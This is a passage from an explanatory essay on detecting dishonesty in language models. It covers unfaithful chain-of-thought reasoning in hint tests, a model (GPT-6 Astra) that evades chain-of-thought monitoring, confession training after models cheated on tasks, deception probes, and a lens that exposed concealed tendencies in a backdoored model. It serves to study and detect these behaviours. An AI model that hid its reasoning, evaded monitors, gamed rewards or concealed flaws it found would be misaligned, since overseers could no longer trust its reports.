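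It is also unclear how far the results apply to a user's own conversations. Some of MASK's prompts openly ask for a falsehood, and a model that writes one to deceive a third party may still be truthful with the person who asked. Even so, companies have treated the results as relevant to safety. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that xAI set a limit of 50% for dishonesty and then released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model with a rate of 71.9%. xAI answered that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. This partly answers worries about propaganda, but programmers also need to know whether the model's statements to them are truthful.

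### What the written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, might show that a model had information that contradicted its answer. Researchers call the text faithful if it mentions what influenced the answer.

Researchers at Anthropic tested in 2025 whether a model's chain of thought mentions what influenced its answer. They gave a model a multiple-choice question, then the same question with a hint that pointed to a particular option. If the model switched to that option, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the researchers could check whether the chain of thought mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

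Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases, and he classified their reasoning in those cases in two ways. He first had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. He also searched the reasoning for telltale words, such as "professor", and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

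| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key appears in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone stole the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Part of the gap comes from what counts as an acknowledgement. A model that writes "the professor says C, but let me work it out", and then finds a reason to choose C, uses the keyword without admitting that the professor influenced its answer. Claude Sonnet 4's figures are probably closer to what a reader wants to know, but nobody checked them against hand-labelled cases.

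By that measure, the models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. To explain the gap, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the classifiers used different criteria. A percentage from one of these tests therefore depends on the hints and the classifier as well as the model.

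By a rough keyword count, the models also mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B, a model from OpenAI, mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers, so someone who read only the answers would not learn that the model had relied on a hint.

A chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint is only weak evidence that the hint had no effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a hint changed an answer, and the model never reports an influence that wasn't there. A chain of thought that reports no influence lowers that chance to about 23% if the model reports 70% of real influences, but only to about 43% if it reports 25% of them.

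The main weakness of these experiments is that researchers know what influenced the answer only because they planted it. A user has no version of her conversation without the influence to compare with. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks instead for inconsistent answers to ordinary questions. A model might answer yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, with a different argument each time. Models that reason at length were more faithful in this study, but not entirely. The method can show that something other than the stated argument influenced the answer, but often can't identify it.

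An incomplete chain of thought can still reveal misbehaviour. OpenAI relies on models' written reasoning to look for it, but its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reports that this is harder than it was with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In tests where OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. The system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

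OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. These two findings are hard to interpret together. If a monitor that reads the chain of thought caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 40% of Astra's, Astra would get half as many flags while misbehaving just as often. OpenAI has other evidence for the improvement, including tests of whether Astra stays within its authorised scope, and testers can judge some of this evidence from what the model does. OpenAI concludes that it needs auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

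Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped design, which runs some of the network's layers repeatedly so the model can do more computation before writing each word. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

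### Confession and introspection

Someone who suspects a model of lying can also ask it. After GPT-4o had answered the pressure prompts, Ren and colleagues removed the pressure, for instance by telling it to step out of its role, and asked whether its previous response was true. Its replies matched MASK's verdict 83.6% of the time. So a model may admit a lie soon after telling it if the pressure to lie is removed.

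In December 2025, OpenAI described a way to train models to report whether they followed their instructions. After answering, the model writes a separate confession in which it lists the instructions it was supposed to follow and states whether it followed each one. A grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a programming task can therefore keep the reward for the task and earn another for admitting that it cheated. It gains nothing by hiding the cheating, provided that the grader can tell a true confession from a false one.

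In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 trained in this way broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so a user also needs to know how often it misbehaved to work out how often it confessed when it did. It would have confessed 78% of the time if it misbehaved in 20% of cases, but only 12% of the time if it misbehaved in 5%.

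A grader that cannot check what the model did may reward a confession that only sounds honest. The model also cannot confess to a mistake it hasn't detected.

Šekrst raised a more basic doubt about whether a model's reports about itself depend on its internal state at all or only imitate human reports. To test this, researchers need to know about an internal state independently of the model's reports, and one way to do that is to put the state there themselves.

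Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether several Claude models from 2025 and earlier could detect a thought planted in their activations. He recorded a model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words to get a pattern for that word. He then told the model that he might plant a thought in its activations, added the pattern in only some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported a planted thought before mentioning the word and then identified it correctly.

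Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey planted the pattern at the best place and strength. In 100 trials without a planted thought, it never claimed to detect one. By the rule of three, its rate of false reports was probably below 3%. Its successes are hard to explain as a general tendency to say yes, because the same patterns did not make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions.

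A correct report is therefore good evidence that a thought was planted, but a denial is very weak evidence that none was. If Lindsey planted a thought in half of the trials, a correct report would raise the probability that he had planted one in a given trial from 50% to at least 87%, while a denial would lower it only to about 44%. In one particularly unconvincing denial, the model said that it detected no planted thought and that the ocean remained calm, although the pattern for "ocean" was in place.

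Lindsey also tested whether a model knows what it meant to say. When he inserted an out-of-place "bread" into its reply, the model called the word an accident. When he also planted the idea of bread in its earlier activations, the model tended to accept the word as its own. Its account of its intentions depended on its internal state, which counts against the view that such statements are mere imitation. But when the model accepted the word, its account was false, because Lindsey had supplied both the word and the intention.

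The main weakness of these experiments is that they are artificial. The researchers tell the model what to look for. The prompts in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up, even state that half the trials will contain a planted thought. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the planted thought. He could confirm only that the model had detected and named the pattern. The model often added that the thought felt intense or out of place, but it may have made that up. Newer models may be better at this, but a model that can name a planted word still may not be able to explain why it recommended one medicine over another.

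### Measuring what a model represents

Researchers can also read a model's activations without asking it anything. The simplest instrument is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activations by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The h's are the activations and b is a constant. The researchers collect activations from honest and dishonest statements, then choose weights that give the dishonest statements high scores.

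In February 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research built such probes for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In one set of training examples, the model stated facts after being told to be honest or dishonest. The researchers then tested the probes on more realistic deceptions, such as hiding an illegal trade from a manager. A probe set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

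An alarm from this probe has a likelihood ratio of at least 95, far higher than any human judge of liars achieves. But if only one response in a thousand is deceptive, a response that triggers the alarm still has less than a 10% chance of being deceptive. The ordinary conversations also had nothing to do with deception, so the false alarm rate could be higher for an honest discussion of fraud if the probe partly responds to the topic. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues thought the method promising but not yet good enough to rely on.

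The main weakness of a probe is that researchers have to supply examples of lies to train it. They can label a statement as a lie if they told the model to lie, or if they can check the fact and have reason to think the model knew it. Neither method helps much when nobody told the model to lie and nobody can check the fact. To detect a lie in that case, researchers have to assume that it looks the same inside the model as the lies they used for training.

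Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described an instrument in July 2026 that needs no examples of lies. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they look for words that a model is ready to say, even if it never says them. They take a point partway through the network and calculate how a small change there would affect the network's final state, both at once and later in the text. They average this effect over a thousand varied texts, which gives a table of numbers, J, for each layer. To read the activations h at that layer, they calculate:

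word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

W is the part of the model that turns a final state into a score for each word, and the other two operations rescale the numbers. The result is a ranked list of words. The averaging picks out what would make the model say "bug", for example, in many different contexts rather than in just one.

The researchers call this instrument the Jacobian lens. They used it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. As the model counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done". When the model read faulty code, the lens showed that it had detected the bug. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens found "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers suppressed such representations, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies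 it had otherwise concealed.

The lens finds only concepts that match a single token (a word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary), although Gurnee and colleagues have extensions for longer phrases. Its readings are mostly meaningless in roughly the first third of the network. The researchers describe the lens as approximate and incomplete, so a word's absence from the readings is weak evidence that the concept is absent from the model.

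The main weakness of the lens is that it gives single words, not statements. A model with "trick" in its activations may be planning a trick, suspecting one or thinking about a magic show. To learn how often the word indicates deception, researchers would have to compare many readings with cases in which they already knew whether the model was deceiving anyone. They therefore need known lies to measure the lens's error rates, though not to build it.

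### "I found no flaw"

Suppose a company asks a model to review the program that calculates its wages, which is 40,000 lines long. The model replies that it found no flaw. Nobody at the company has time to read the whole program. The company could look for signs that the reply was dishonest in several ways:

- It could ask again in fresh conversations, without mentioning that everyone hopes to launch on Monday, and ask which part of the program is most likely to be wrong. If the model now names a serious fault, the deadline may have affected its first answer. If it gives the same answer every time, the answer is stable but could still be false.
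- The chain of thought might show that the model noticed an odd rounding rule and decided not to mention it, or that it opened only 30 of the 200 files. If nothing suspicious appears, the company has learned less, especially if the model tends to leave things out.
- A confession might admit the unopened files. The company can compare this with a log of the files the model opened, so it doesn't have to take the confession on trust.
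- A deception probe might raise an alarm when the model writes that it found nothing. Most alarms may be false, but one would be a good reason to pay a programmer to look.
- The Jacobian lens might show "bug" or "error" while the model reads line 9,114. This would be the most useful finding, because the programmer could go to that line and see for herself.

If the model never noticed the flaw, all five methods could miss it. The model's answers would be consistent, its reasoning would hide nothing, and there would be no lie for it to confess or for the probe to detect. Nothing would make the lens show "bug". Five clean results would then be no better evidence that the program is sound than one, because they would all have the same cause.

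The company also needs to know how good the model is at finding flaws. Say there is a 50% chance that the program has a serious one, and the model never reports a flaw in a sound program. The table gives the chance that a flaw remains after the model says it found none:

| Share of flaws the model notices | If it reports every flaw it notices | If it hides one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29% | 32% |
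| 95% | 5% | 13% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% |

If the model notices 60% of flaws, proving that it is perfectly honest would lower the risk by just three percentage points. If it notices 99% of them, nearly all the remaining risk comes from flaws it hides. So evidence of honesty becomes more valuable as models become more competent. This evidence is even more valuable if a model hides flaws selectively, for example in code it wrote.

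The company can estimate the first column by planting flaws in a copy of the program and asking the model to review it. If the model finds 30 out of 50, it probably notices somewhere between 45% and 75% of flaws like these. But a programmer can plant only the kinds of flaw she can think of, and real flaws that survived earlier reviews may be harder to spot.
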